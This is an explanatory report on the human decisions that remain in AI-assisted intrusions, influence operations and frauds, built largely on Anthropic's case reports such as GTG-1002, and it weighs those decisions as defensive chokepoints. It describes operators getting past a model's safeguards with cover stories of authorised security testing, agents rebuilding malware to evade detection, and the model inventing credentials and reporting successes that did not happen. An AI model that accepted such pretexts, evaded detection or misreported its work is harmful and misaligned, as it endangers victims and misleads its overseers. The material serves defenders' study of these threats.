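# Human decisions that remain in AI-assisted attacks, and whether they can be used to stop them

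## What counts as a human decision point, and when it is a chokepoint

AI-assisted attacks are computer intrusions, covert influence operations and frauds in which an AI model does work that people used to do. In many cases that companies documented in 2025 and 2026, the model did most of that work. People still chose the victims, approved some steps, appeared on video calls and moved the money.

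A human decision point is a moment in an attack when a person must choose, approve, check or appear before the attack can go on. That person is usually the operator, who sets up, directs or supervises the attack, but can also be a hired helper or the victim. For example, an attacker who demands a ransom earns nothing from it until someone on the victim's side agrees to pay.

Defenders care about human decision points because people are slow and few in number, and they can be arrested. But a decision point is useful to defenders only if it is a chokepoint, meaning a step that many attacks must pass through, that defenders can observe or act on, and that attackers cannot easily replace.

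### How the three kinds of attack run

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) drew on their work at the defence company Lockheed Martin to divide an intrusion into seven phases. The intruder picks a target and studies it (reconnaissance), packs malicious code into something the victim will open, such as a PDF (weaponization), and sends it (delivery). The code runs by taking advantage of a software flaw or a trusting user (exploitation) and sets up a back door (installation). The back door connects to a server that the intruder controls (command and control). Only then can the intruder pursue their goal (actions on objectives), typically exfiltration, or copying data out of the victim's systems. In 2011, a person typed the commands in the last two phases.

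An influence operation tries to sway opinion by deception, usually while hiding its sponsor. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, traced several through a ten-link chain that also fits scams and hacking. One was PeaceData, a fake news site that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", ran in 2020. The operators first acquired a web domain, email addresses, social media accounts and a PayPal account. They invented editors and gave them computer-generated faces. Then they advertised for freelance writers, paid real people in the target countries for articles, added a political slant to some articles and posted links in sympathetic Facebook groups. When investigators exposed the site, the operators denied everything, even to their own contributors.

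*MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) sorts what fraudsters do into seven goals: reconnaissance, gathering resources, gaining access, avoiding detection, positioning, execution and monetization. Monetization, or cash-out, is when the criminal turns stolen money, data or access into funds they can spend. A romance-baiting scam combines several of these goals. A stranger sends a "wrong number" text, keeps up a warm conversation for weeks or months, and eventually recommends a fake cryptocurrency platform. The victim sees early gains and may even withdraw some money. After the victim deposits larger sums, the criminals charge invented fees to return them and launder the proceeds.

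An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a prompt for each step. More ambitious attackers add an attack framework, which is software that divides an attack into tasks, assigns them to agents and tracks the results. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a framework that split an intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, each of which looked legitimate on its own. It also saved the attack's progress so that work could resume days later. Similar software can write and publish articles in batches for an influence operation, or hold thousands of conversations at once for a fraud. Operators often add standing instructions, which are saved files that an agent follows across many sessions, so that nobody has to direct each one.

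### What people still supply

We distinguish five human contributions to an AI-assisted attack. First, people choose the goal and the target. Second, they give permission to go further, for example from looking at a network to breaking into it. If an agent stops and waits for that permission, the pause is an approval gate. Third, they check results, because a model may report a password that does not work or a secret that turns out to be public. Fourth, they provide the physical or legal presence that some steps need, such as a face on a live call, a voice, an identity document or a bank account in somebody's name. Fifth, they use the gains, for example by spending the money, selling the data or reading the stolen mail.

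Permission and checking are easy to confuse because one click can do both, but they may well disappear at different speeds. Operators check an agent's work because models are unreliable, so they have less reason to check as models improve. Permission depends more on how much risk the operator will accept, since even a perfectly accurate agent could be about to attack a target that brings unwelcome attention. Presence differs from both because it may involve no decision about the attack. For example, a fraud may depend on a gig worker who appears on a video call to reassure the victim, even if that worker decides nothing about the fraud.

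None of this depends on how much of the labour people do. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence, drawing on interviews with 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and chatted with them, largely from scripts. The other 13% handled the final extraction of money, oversight, laundering and technical work. Once a victim trusted them, the chat workers had to pass the victim to a senior specialist. One trafficked worker recalled that even early on, the team, not the person typing, decided whether to keep pursuing someone.

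A syndicate could therefore replace its whole chat floor with AI while the same people kept making the important choices. The chat work does look replaceable. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text for a week with two partners, one human and one secretly an AI agent. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% complied when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human did. The sample was small, and the human partners were trained university staff without a scammer's months of practice. The researchers expect people to keep handling the final extraction, because insiders called it too critical to hand to a machine. The insiders' view reflects what syndicates were willing to risk by 2025 and doesn't establish that a model would fail at the job.

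A figure like "80 to 90% automated", which Anthropic gave for the espionage campaign it labels GTG-1002, is weak evidence of who was in charge, because approving a break-in takes a person far less time than carrying it out. (GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for groups or people it has found misusing AI.) Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that people running AI-assisted intrusions were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and profiting from what they found. It also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a human had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

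Even a small human share of the work limits the scale of attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats human involvement as a bottleneck whose removal could let attackers launch far more attacks. An operator with time to read twenty reports a day can approve at most twenty break-ins a day, however fast the agents work.

### Breaking one link

The idea that defenders can stop an attack at a single step comes from military doctrine, where a "kill chain" is the sequence of finding, tracking and striking a target. A failure at any step interrupts the whole sequence. Hutchins and colleagues applied this idea to defending against intrusions. They described seven phases that an intruder has to complete, so the defender needs to block only one. For each phase, they listed ways a defender might detect, deny, disrupt or degrade the activity, or deceive the intruder.

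Their main example is from March 2009, when Lockheed Martin's incident team caught three malicious emails in three weeks. The first two posed as notices about aerospace and missile-defence events, and both exploited a known flaw in Adobe's PDF software. The third had the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup" and carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to defenders. Although the exploit was new, the intruders had sent the email through the same internet address as the second one, and it installed the same back door as both earlier ones. The team recognised the repeated parts and blocked the attack.

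This worked because, as Hutchins and colleagues argued, intruders have to reuse tools and servers to keep their attacks economical. Each reused part gives defenders something to look for. AI weakens that argument for any link made of code. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. A link that depends on a particular person's face, judgement or bank account may be harder to rebuild, which is the main reason to look for chokepoints among the human decisions.

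Breaking a link stops an attempt but may not stop the attacker. Nimmo and Hutchins recount that after Meta blocked the web domains of Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated European news sites, the operators created hundreds of new ones. Moving to another tool, route or person after a block is called displacement, and any estimate of a chokepoint's value has to allow for it.

### Four tests and their product

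Whether a step is a chokepoint comes down to four questions. How many attacks pass through it? How often can defenders see it? If they act there, how often does the attack stop? And how often does it stay stopped, because the attacker cannot cheaply find a substitute? If each answer is a share of the cases left over from the question before, multiplying them gives the share of all attacks that action at this step would prevent:

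value of a chokepoint = share passing × share seen × share stopped × share that stay stopped

The numbers in this example are invented. Criminals attempt 1,000 frauds, and in 600 of them the money has to pass through a bank account in a real person's name. Banks notice half of those accounts, or 300. Freezing them interrupts 210 frauds, since in the other 90 the money has already left. In 126 of the 210, the criminals find another account and complete the fraud, which leaves 84 prevented. The share of attempted frauds prevented is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.084, or 8.4%.

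Now suppose that in 900 of the same 1,000 frauds, the operator personally approves each victim before the agent asks for money. Compared with the bank account, more frauds pass through this step, blocking it works more often (80% of the time), and more of the blocked frauds stay blocked (50%). But the operator gives the approval in private, and defenders learn of it in only 5% of cases. Blocking the approval therefore prevents 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.018 of the frauds, or 18 out of 1,000. That is less than a quarter as many as blocking the bank account prevents, even though the approval does better on three of the four tests.

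The product is a rough guide. It leaves out the benefit of delaying an attack or gathering evidence that leads to a later arrest, and the harm to honest customers whose accounts a bank freezes by mistake. The last share also tends to shrink as attackers adapt.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) looks for something similar from the attacker's side. It combines incident data from the security firm Mandiant with experts' estimates of the relative cost of each phase of past attacks. An expensive phase is a bottleneck for the attacker and is probably hard to replace, but it may still be invisible to everyone else.

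### Decisions made out of sight

When an essential decision is useless to defenders, the most common reason is that they cannot see it. Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator already had topics, talking points and reusable templates, and Anthropic's investigators concluded that most of the planning was done offline before the first prompt. The planning decisions shaped the whole operation, but the AI provider (a company that serves a model to users and can see at least part of how they use it) could see only their results.

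A provider may also be unable to see the later stages. In another of Anthropic's cases, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, which then ran it on its own premises with local models. Banning the consultant's account ended the engineering help but left the platform running. The same problem arises with any open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run it where the developer can't see it. An approval gate in a framework built on such a model may exist only on the attacker's computer.

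The standard descriptions of attacks leave out many of these decisions on purpose. Nimmo and Hutchins restrict their kill chain to behaviour that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, and they exclude an operation's strategic goal because outsiders can only guess at it. Bergeron and colleagues include a technique only if the bank can see its effects. This is sensible for people building defences, but a private human choice can be essential to an attack and still be missing from these descriptions.

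### What case reports can show

Most of the evidence on who decided what comes from companies describing attacks on, or through, their own services. A detailed report can show that a person approved a particular step, or that an attack succeeded without such approval, but it is much weaker evidence of how common either is.

Each company sees a different part of an attack. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could see only the use of Claude, and it loses sight of an influence operation when the content is posted. A social media platform usually starts to see the operation at about that point. Defenders inside a victim's network may see even less, because most detected intrusions reveal only a single phase, according to Hutchins and colleagues. If a report mentions no human approval, the attack may have had none, or the operator may have given it where the reporting company couldn't see.

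Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic described its 2026 cases as the "most notable and novel" it had found and said they were not typical. Attacks that nobody caught are missing, and they probably differ from those that were caught, because an operator who runs a local model and keeps plans offline is harder to catch than one who types them into a commercial service. So the published cases can't show what share of all attacks pass a given step, which is the first number in the product.

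Interviews with insiders fill some of the gap, because they cover decisions that no service logs. They are also skewed, because 115 of the 145 people Gressel and colleagues interviewed were low-level workers, who knew the scripts well but saw much less of what happened after they handed a victim over.

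## How people and AI divided the work in the 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in November 2025 and compared it with a data-extortion case from its August report. The company wrote that people had directed the extortion throughout but stepped in much less often in the espionage campaign, even though that attack was larger.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the extortion case, GTG-2002. One criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run software, to steal data and then threatened to publish it. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services, and there may have been 17 or more in a single month. The criminal gave the model standing instructions containing a cover story about authorised security testing, preferred methods of attack and rules for ranking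 targets. As the criminal carried out break-ins, the model gave advice and ran commands.

This baseline is less clear-cut than Anthropic later made it sound. In August, Anthropic wrote that the model had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how to get into a network, which data to take and how much ransom to demand. In its mock-up of a session summary, the criminal had also "disabled confirmations", presumably the prompts at which Claude Code asks for permission to act. So the extortionist gave the model plenty of freedom, but seems to have stayed in the session and asked for help as each problem came up. GTG-1002's operators instead put most of their directions into software beforehand and came back at set points. The two cases differ more clearly in when people gave directions than in how much they left to the model.

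### Who acted and who decided in each phase

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Much of the human work came before the attacks began. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that building the attack framework was the hardest part of the system and the "human intensive" part. People had to write the framework and connect it to open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers.

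Anthropic divides what followed into six phases. In the first, an operator chose a target and entered it into the framework. The operators also had to get Claude to cooperate, so they posed as staff of a legitimate security firm running a defensive test. Anthropic rates the AI's role in this phase as minimal.

Reconnaissance came next, and Claude did it almost alone. It worked on several targets at once, kept a separate record for each and catalogued hundreds of services. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the victim's internal network and picked out the most valuable systems, including databases. According to Klein, Claude then sent the operator a list of what it had found and did not start testing for weaknesses until the operator had reviewed the list.

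In the third phase, Claude searched for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested the code and wrote up the evidence. An operator read the findings and approved the break-in. By then, Claude had provoked a response from the target's systems to confirm that the flaw was usable, so the approval came well after the first contact with the network.

Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, tried them on further systems and worked out which systems each one gave access to. Anthropic describes the human role in this fourth phase differently in two places. In its overview, operators authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through the network. In its detailed account, they only reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". If the detailed account is right, the model could move between ordinary systems without human approval each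 time.

Anthropic reported that Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted records, looked for proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. A person then approved the final choice of data to take.

It is unclear how much that approval controlled. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude downloads the complete results to a "local system" before the operator reviews anything. If that system was the attackers' machine, the data had already left the victim, and the operator was only deciding what to keep. But MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, treats this step as gathering the data in one place before exfiltration. A defender who interrupted the approval would keep the data safe only if the catalogue's reading is correct.

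The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others. Claude kept organised notes on the services, credentials and data it had found, so that a different operator could take over. Anthropic found signs that the group then passed its lasting access to other teams, but could not see what those teams decided to do with it.

### Three approval gates

Operators therefore had to give approval at three main points: before moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, before using stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and before settling what data to take. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, described the same three points under oath in December 2025. His testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

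Operators sometimes refused approval or questioned the model's results. Technology Magazine (2026) repeats an interview in which Klein recalled them telling Claude "Yes, continue" at some of these points and "Don't continue" at others. He also recalled them saying that a result didn't look right and asking Claude whether it was sure. Neither Klein nor Graham has said how often operators refused.

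Graham also told the committee that the attack "fundamentally required" a person at these points, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the pauses happened. The group wrote the framework itself, so it could probably have removed the pauses, as some later intruders did in their own software. The operators may have kept them because they distrusted the model's results, or because someone senior wanted to approve any break-in at a foreign government agency. Anthropic's account doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so we can't tell from it whether more reliable models would make the pauses unnecessary.

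Anthropic estimated that there were "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". It uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and for the work against a single target. The second meaning fits the phases much better, since choosing the target, reviewing the reconnaissance and passing the three gates makes five decisions. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, took the estimate to cover the entire operation, but four to six decisions would not even be enough to choose 30 targets one at a time. If the estimate is per target, people made at most 120 to 180 decisions across the whole operation. The real number was probably well below that, because most of the break-in attempts failed and would not have reached the later gates.

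### How many operations one person could supervise

Anthropic published two examples with timings. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, breaking in and exploring the network, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on review.

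These figures allow a rough estimate of how far one person's attention could stretch. Suppose an agent works for a while and then waits for its review. Each operation needs the reviewer only for the review itself, so the reviewer can handle others in the meantime:

operations per reviewer = (AI time + review time) ÷ review time

For the break-in, the shortest AI time and the longest review give the low end, (60 + 10) ÷ 10 = 7 operations. The longest AI time and the shortest review give the high end, (240 + 2) ÷ 2 = 121. For the database example, the low end is (120 + 20) ÷ 20 = 7 and the high end is (360 + 5) ÷ 5 = 73.

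Five people running seven operations each could have covered all 30 targets at once, as could one person able to run 121. Anthropic has not published the number of operators. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. That is closer to seven than to 121, although workers and parallel operations aren't quite comparable.

The sum is based on reviews arriving one after another, but several agents may finish together and have to wait. It leaves out the time a reviewer needs to remember which network they are looking at. It also leaves out the work of building the framework, setting up accounts and getting round Claude's safeguards, which people had to do before there was anything to review.

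Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm and took weekends off, and Graham added that they stopped for lunch. An agent that reached a gate at 7pm would have waited until morning for a reviewer. These hours are modest evidence that the agents depended on people, because more of the activity could have continued overnight if the agents had needed only a few minutes of attention a day.

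The length of the review affects the result most. Increasing it from ten minutes to twenty in the low case cuts the reviewer's capacity from 7 operations to 4, and increasing it from two minutes to ten in the high case cuts capacity from 121 to 25. So an operator who has to check results carefully loses much of the advantage of using agents.

### Why the operators had to check

Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, including credentials. Graham testified that the model also reported successes that had not happened, and that operators had to spend extra time checking its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

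Some of this checking doesn't need a person. Software can test a password by trying to log in, and GTG-1002's framework already confirmed flaws automatically by looking for a response from the target. Judging whether a stolen document is secret, or whether the agency that ordered the operation would want it, is harder to automate because it depends on knowing what is already public and what the agency is looking for.

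Two minutes also seems very short for checking up to four hours of an unreliable agent's work. In that time, an operator could read a summary and approve the work, but could hardly verify much of it. Either the quickest reviews involved little checking, or the operators checked the work at some other point that Anthropic's example leaves out. Without a published error rate, it is hard to tell how much the agent's mistakes slowed the group down.

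### What outside researchers disputed

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's report within a day of its release, mostly for what it left out. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. An offensive-security specialist who goes by djnn said, according to the technology news site The Stack, that threat reports normally identify the attackers' tools and give defenders something to search for, but that hardly anything in this one was verifiable.

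Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements, and had chosen not to publish them. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Private sharing may well have helped those partners, but it gives everyone else no way to check the account. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) noted that independent researchers had disputed the case for this reason, and that only Anthropic's monitoring had picked up the activity. The MITRE ATT&CK entry relies almost entirely on Anthropic's report, so it does not independently confirm the account.

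Indicators would not have shown who decided what, though. An internet address can show that an intruder was present, but not whether a person approved the intrusion. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked to see more relevant evidence, namely prompts, code samples and failures. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders still did not know how often people had to intervene, where the model had gone wrong or which tasks ordinary tools could have done as well.

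Several academics doubted the claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. She thought existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the account was likely overstated, because state-backed groups have automated parts of their work for years.

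Anthropic has used the figure for several different things. In the full report, it is the AI's share of "tactical work", with people supplying 10 to 20% of "total effort". In the summary, it is the AI's share of the whole campaign. In Graham's written testimony, it is the share of campaign tasks, and in his spoken statement, the share of work that had previously required humans. None of these is obviously a measure of time. In the two timed examples, the human share of the combined time ranges from under 1% to about 14%. The AI's share would be lower if the total included building the framework, which took a lot of human work, but nobody outside the group can estimate how much lower.

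Anthropic based the figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it has not published the calculation. The day after publishing its summary, it corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Even the slower rate is too fast for someone typing, but a script could match it, so speed alone doesn't show that the model was choosing the next step.

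A better record would solve only part of the problem. Check Point Research describes a later breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which investigators recovered files from the attacker's servers. The files recorded 1,088 prompts from the operator and 5,317 commands that AI carried out. If each prompt or command counts as one action, the AI's share is 83%, close to Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002. But this count gives a prompt that sends the agent after a new agency the same weight as a command that lists the files in a folder.

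Anthropic's staff have since, in effect, accepted part of Beaumont's criticism. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk attackers, and some low-risk attackers used more. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group stood out because it used an agent to chain ordinary techniques together. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, had similarly told Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that the new part was how far the AI ran the sequence itself.

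Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. A company with an interest in making AI look dangerous might well exaggerate how much its model did alone, which is a good reason to distrust the 80 to 90% figure. The same interest makes Anthropic's reports of approval gates and invented results more believable, because both make the attack look less autonomous. Critics such as Mitrokotsa also accept that people supervised the important steps. The gates are therefore among the better-supported parts of Anthropic's account, even though all the direct evidence for them comes from the company itself. The percentage is too loosely defined to compare with figures from other attacks.

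## What intruders still decided for themselves in 2026

Several intruders whom Anthropic caught between December 2025 and August 2026 gave their agents more freedom than GTG-1002's operators, who approved each break-in. Anthropic describes cases ranging from people asking Claude for help with malware to groups of agents attacking several victims at once, for hours or days, with minimal supervision. It found that people kept choosing targets, reviewing results and making money, but this fits some of these cases better than others.

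Almost all the evidence on who decided what comes from Anthropic. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* covers the same cases but relies on Anthropic's account. Microsoft separately described one group's attacks on hotel wifi in July 2026, which supports Anthropic's account of the technique but not of who approved its use.

### Two espionage groups

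GTG-20006 is a Russian-speaking espionage operation that Anthropic connects to the well-known hacking group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Several of its processes ran unattended. AI agents rebuilt malware that had been detected, and AI workflows registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens, which keep a user signed in, and copied files from victims' cloud storage.

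In the phishing work, the operator mostly came back to revise "skills", files that tell Claude Code how to do a particular task. People were more involved in the intrusions. Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved through networks under the operator's direction, and a person made each targeting decision.

The Chinese-speaking operators of GTG-10007 probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations. Much of its research continued while its members were away. AI agents examined the code of network appliances, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote an exploit and tested it on a copy of the appliance in the group's own lab, revising it until it worked. One workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Thirteen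 other agents ran on a schedule, downloading public material such as US military contract notices. Other software summarised and scored this material and sent digests to a portal.

The operators built these systems, read their output and took part in intrusions once an automated exploit or a weak password had given them access. An AI assistant still did much of the work of exploring the network and gathering passwords. Anthropic found that the operators worked hands-on only against victims in China, although their agents also targeted foreign governments. The group also obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. If both statements are right, the agents presumably took those records without an operator working alongside them.

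### Data thieves and a hacktivist

GTG-50014 covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. One French-speaking affiliate used ten cloud computers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The system tested the credentials it found and posted the working ones to a Telegram group in real time. That search and a similar one for developers' credentials on the code-sharing site GitHub gave the affiliate a way into most of the victims that Anthropic confirmed.

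Another affiliate specialised in breaking into software suppliers to reach their customers. After one breach, it took data belonging to roughly 200 customer organisations. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from more than 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did nearly all the work.

That speed doesn't show whether a person approved anything, because forty companies in 34 hours is one every 51 minutes, which is enough time for someone to approve each one. Anthropic says the affiliates usually gave Claude a general goal, such as making use of a particular company's credential, and left it to study the system, write and run scripts, and keep going until it finished. Very often, according to Anthropic, the operator may not have understood the system the agent was searching. Such an operator can still tell the agent to stop or continue,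 but can't do much to check its work.

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal operation that had previously broken into hotel booking and financial platforms. In 2026 it attacked AI companies to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. It used two workflows that left the operator different amounts to decide. In one, the operator kept a "scope file" for each target. Agents explored and attacked the target, retested anything that seemed to work, added it to a report and moved on to the next target. In the other, agents tested web applications for flaws without supervision and exploited the flaws in the same run. GTG-1002 had an approval gate between testing and exploitation. After GTG-50020 found an attack that worked, it repeated the attack with small changes against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

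GTG-50029 was a lone French-speaking hacktivist who used stolen AI keys in spring 2026 to target European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. A framework managed sub-agents that reviewed code and explored websites before and after logging in. At a company that ran a platform for political campaigns, agents used an exposed search page to take about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

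The hacktivist still did a lot personally. They used Claude to develop and debug a new exploit for the website software WordPress, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. They also built a search engine from stolen data that let visitors search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

Anthropic places GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 at the most autonomous end of its range. For the hacktivist, that description fits some tasks much better than the whole campaign. Anthropic also cites GTG-20006 as an example both of close human direction and of jobs that ran with no human involvement. It therefore makes more sense to judge autonomy by task than by attacker.

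### Where the pattern fits and where it doesn't

People clearly chose the targets in three of the five cases. GTG-20006 kept returning to Ukrainian officials and drone technology, GTG-50020's operator wrote a file for each target, and the hacktivist's victims all had some connection to European politics. But even GTG-20006 used AI to gather public information and build lists of people to phish. It also compromised at least three companies that run hotel wifi and collected data from everyone who connected. People used that data to decide which guests to pursue further, so they chose individual targets only after the collection had started.

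People chose the targets in all five cases only if choosing a category of victim counts. In GTG-10007 and GTG-50014, people decided what sort of organisation or mistake to look for, and software identified the specific organisations. GTG-10007's operators told the scanning agents which sectors to start with, but each sweep added new targets to the next one. In GTG-50014, the affiliate who searched Android apps could not have known beforehand which companies had left a working key in their code.

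Review of the AI's findings seems to have changed more since 2025. GTG-1002's operators had to deal with passwords and break-ins that their AI had made up. GTG-50020's agents retested findings to confirm that they gave working access before adding them to the report, and GTG-50029 used sub-agents to vet findings from different AI models. These automated checks may not have caught every error, but they took over some of the review that people had done a year earlier.

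People mainly kept the job of judging whether the stolen material was valuable. GTG-20006's operators, for instance, spent several days working out the design of a stolen drone vision system, including its parts and suppliers. In one passage, Anthropic describes this human role as "reviewing exfiltration", which doesn't specify whether the review comes before or after the data leaves. The same ambiguity exists for GTG-1002. GTG-20006's scheduled jobs copied files from cloud storage with nobody involved, so any review of those files must have come afterwards, too late to keep the data safe.

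Making money fits the pattern least well, because only GTG-50014 and GTG-50020 were clearly trying to do so, through extortion and the sale of stolen data or access. GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 were spying, and the hacktivist published what they stole. The pattern fits better if it covers any use of the stolen material, since people seem to have decided what that use would be in every case.

AI may have been capable of making the decisions that people kept. Choosing a sector to attack takes a person a few minutes, so handing the choice to an agent would save little time, and the person would lose control over whom the attack provokes. All five groups used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, so these cases are weak evidence of how much people would still have to do themselves if they used the best AI available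 in 2026.

### Deciding once for many victims

An operator can make the same decision through an approval gate or a standing instruction. Suppose an operator wants agents to break into online shops but leave hospitals alone. With an approval gate, the agent stops when it finds a flaw and asks the operator, who looks at the organisation and answers. If the operator instead writes the rule down before the attack as a standing instruction, the agent applies it whenever it finds a flaw, and the operator may not learn the victim's name until the break-in is over.

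This changes how the human work grows:

decisions with approval gates = number of targets × gates per target

decisions with standing instructions = instructions written + later revisions

With gates, twice as many targets means twice as many decisions. With standing instructions, it may mean no extra decisions at all.

*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes the clearest example. A Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker's instructions outlined some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Within about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at sites belonging to more than 100 companies. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours.

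At GTG-1002's rate of 2 to 10 minutes per review, one approval for each of those 1,200 sites would have taken 40 to 200 hours. One person could just about have managed that in three weeks, but it would have been most of a full-time job.

This case is unusually good evidence of how little instruction a hacker had to give the agents. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had found exposed copies of Cairn, the open-source platform on which the hacker ran the agents, and could watch the activity there. Reuters then reviewed the records itself and identified victims. Fagerland concluded that agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. The hacker had still chosen what kind of site to attack, just as GTG-10007's operators had chosen sectors.

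The extortionist in GTG-2002 had already used standing instructions in 2025. GTG-10007 saved its instructions along with target lists and stolen passwords, so that agents could resume a campaign where they had left off. GTG-50020's scope files were a halfway stage, in which the operator made a decision for each target but didn't have to approve each step against it.

The instructions don't have to be expert, either. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that a novice had breached 14 companies while AI agents did the practical work. Someone who can't plan an intrusion well may therefore still be able to start one.

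A bad instruction affects every victim until somebody notices, so attackers have a reason to watch their agents and adjust the files, as GTG-20006's operator did. In an October Fortune article, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Forlini (2026) describes hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters". The phrase suits GTG-20006 better than the article's main example, the Cairn hacker, who according to Forlini had no more work to do after sending the agents off.

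Two researchers told Fortune why agents need less supervision than before. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that models had become better at coding and could now operate other software to complete a task. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, said that agents can run day and night for a fraction of what human attackers cost. Their comments explain the trend but aren't first-hand evidence of how closely any particular hacker supervises their agents.

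The hours of an attack give a rough indication of whether people are still approving its steps, even when the instructions can't be seen. GTG-1002 mostly kept to a working day with a break for lunch. In October 2026, Dax Raad, the founder of the coding platform OpenCode, said that an AI model had been attacking his company "non-stop" for 48 hours. A month later, Sabin (2026) reported in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* that widely available tools were helping hackers attack around the clock. One person could not have approved every step of a 48-hour attack without losing sleep, but a team working in shifts could have, so constant activity is only modest evidence that human approval is no longer required.

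### Why more autonomy doesn't mean more harm

Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as "separate axes" because it found that a person directed every step of some of the worst breaches. Autonomy makes an operation faster, cheaper and larger. The harm to a victim depends on other things, such as what data the victim holds and what the attacker does with it.

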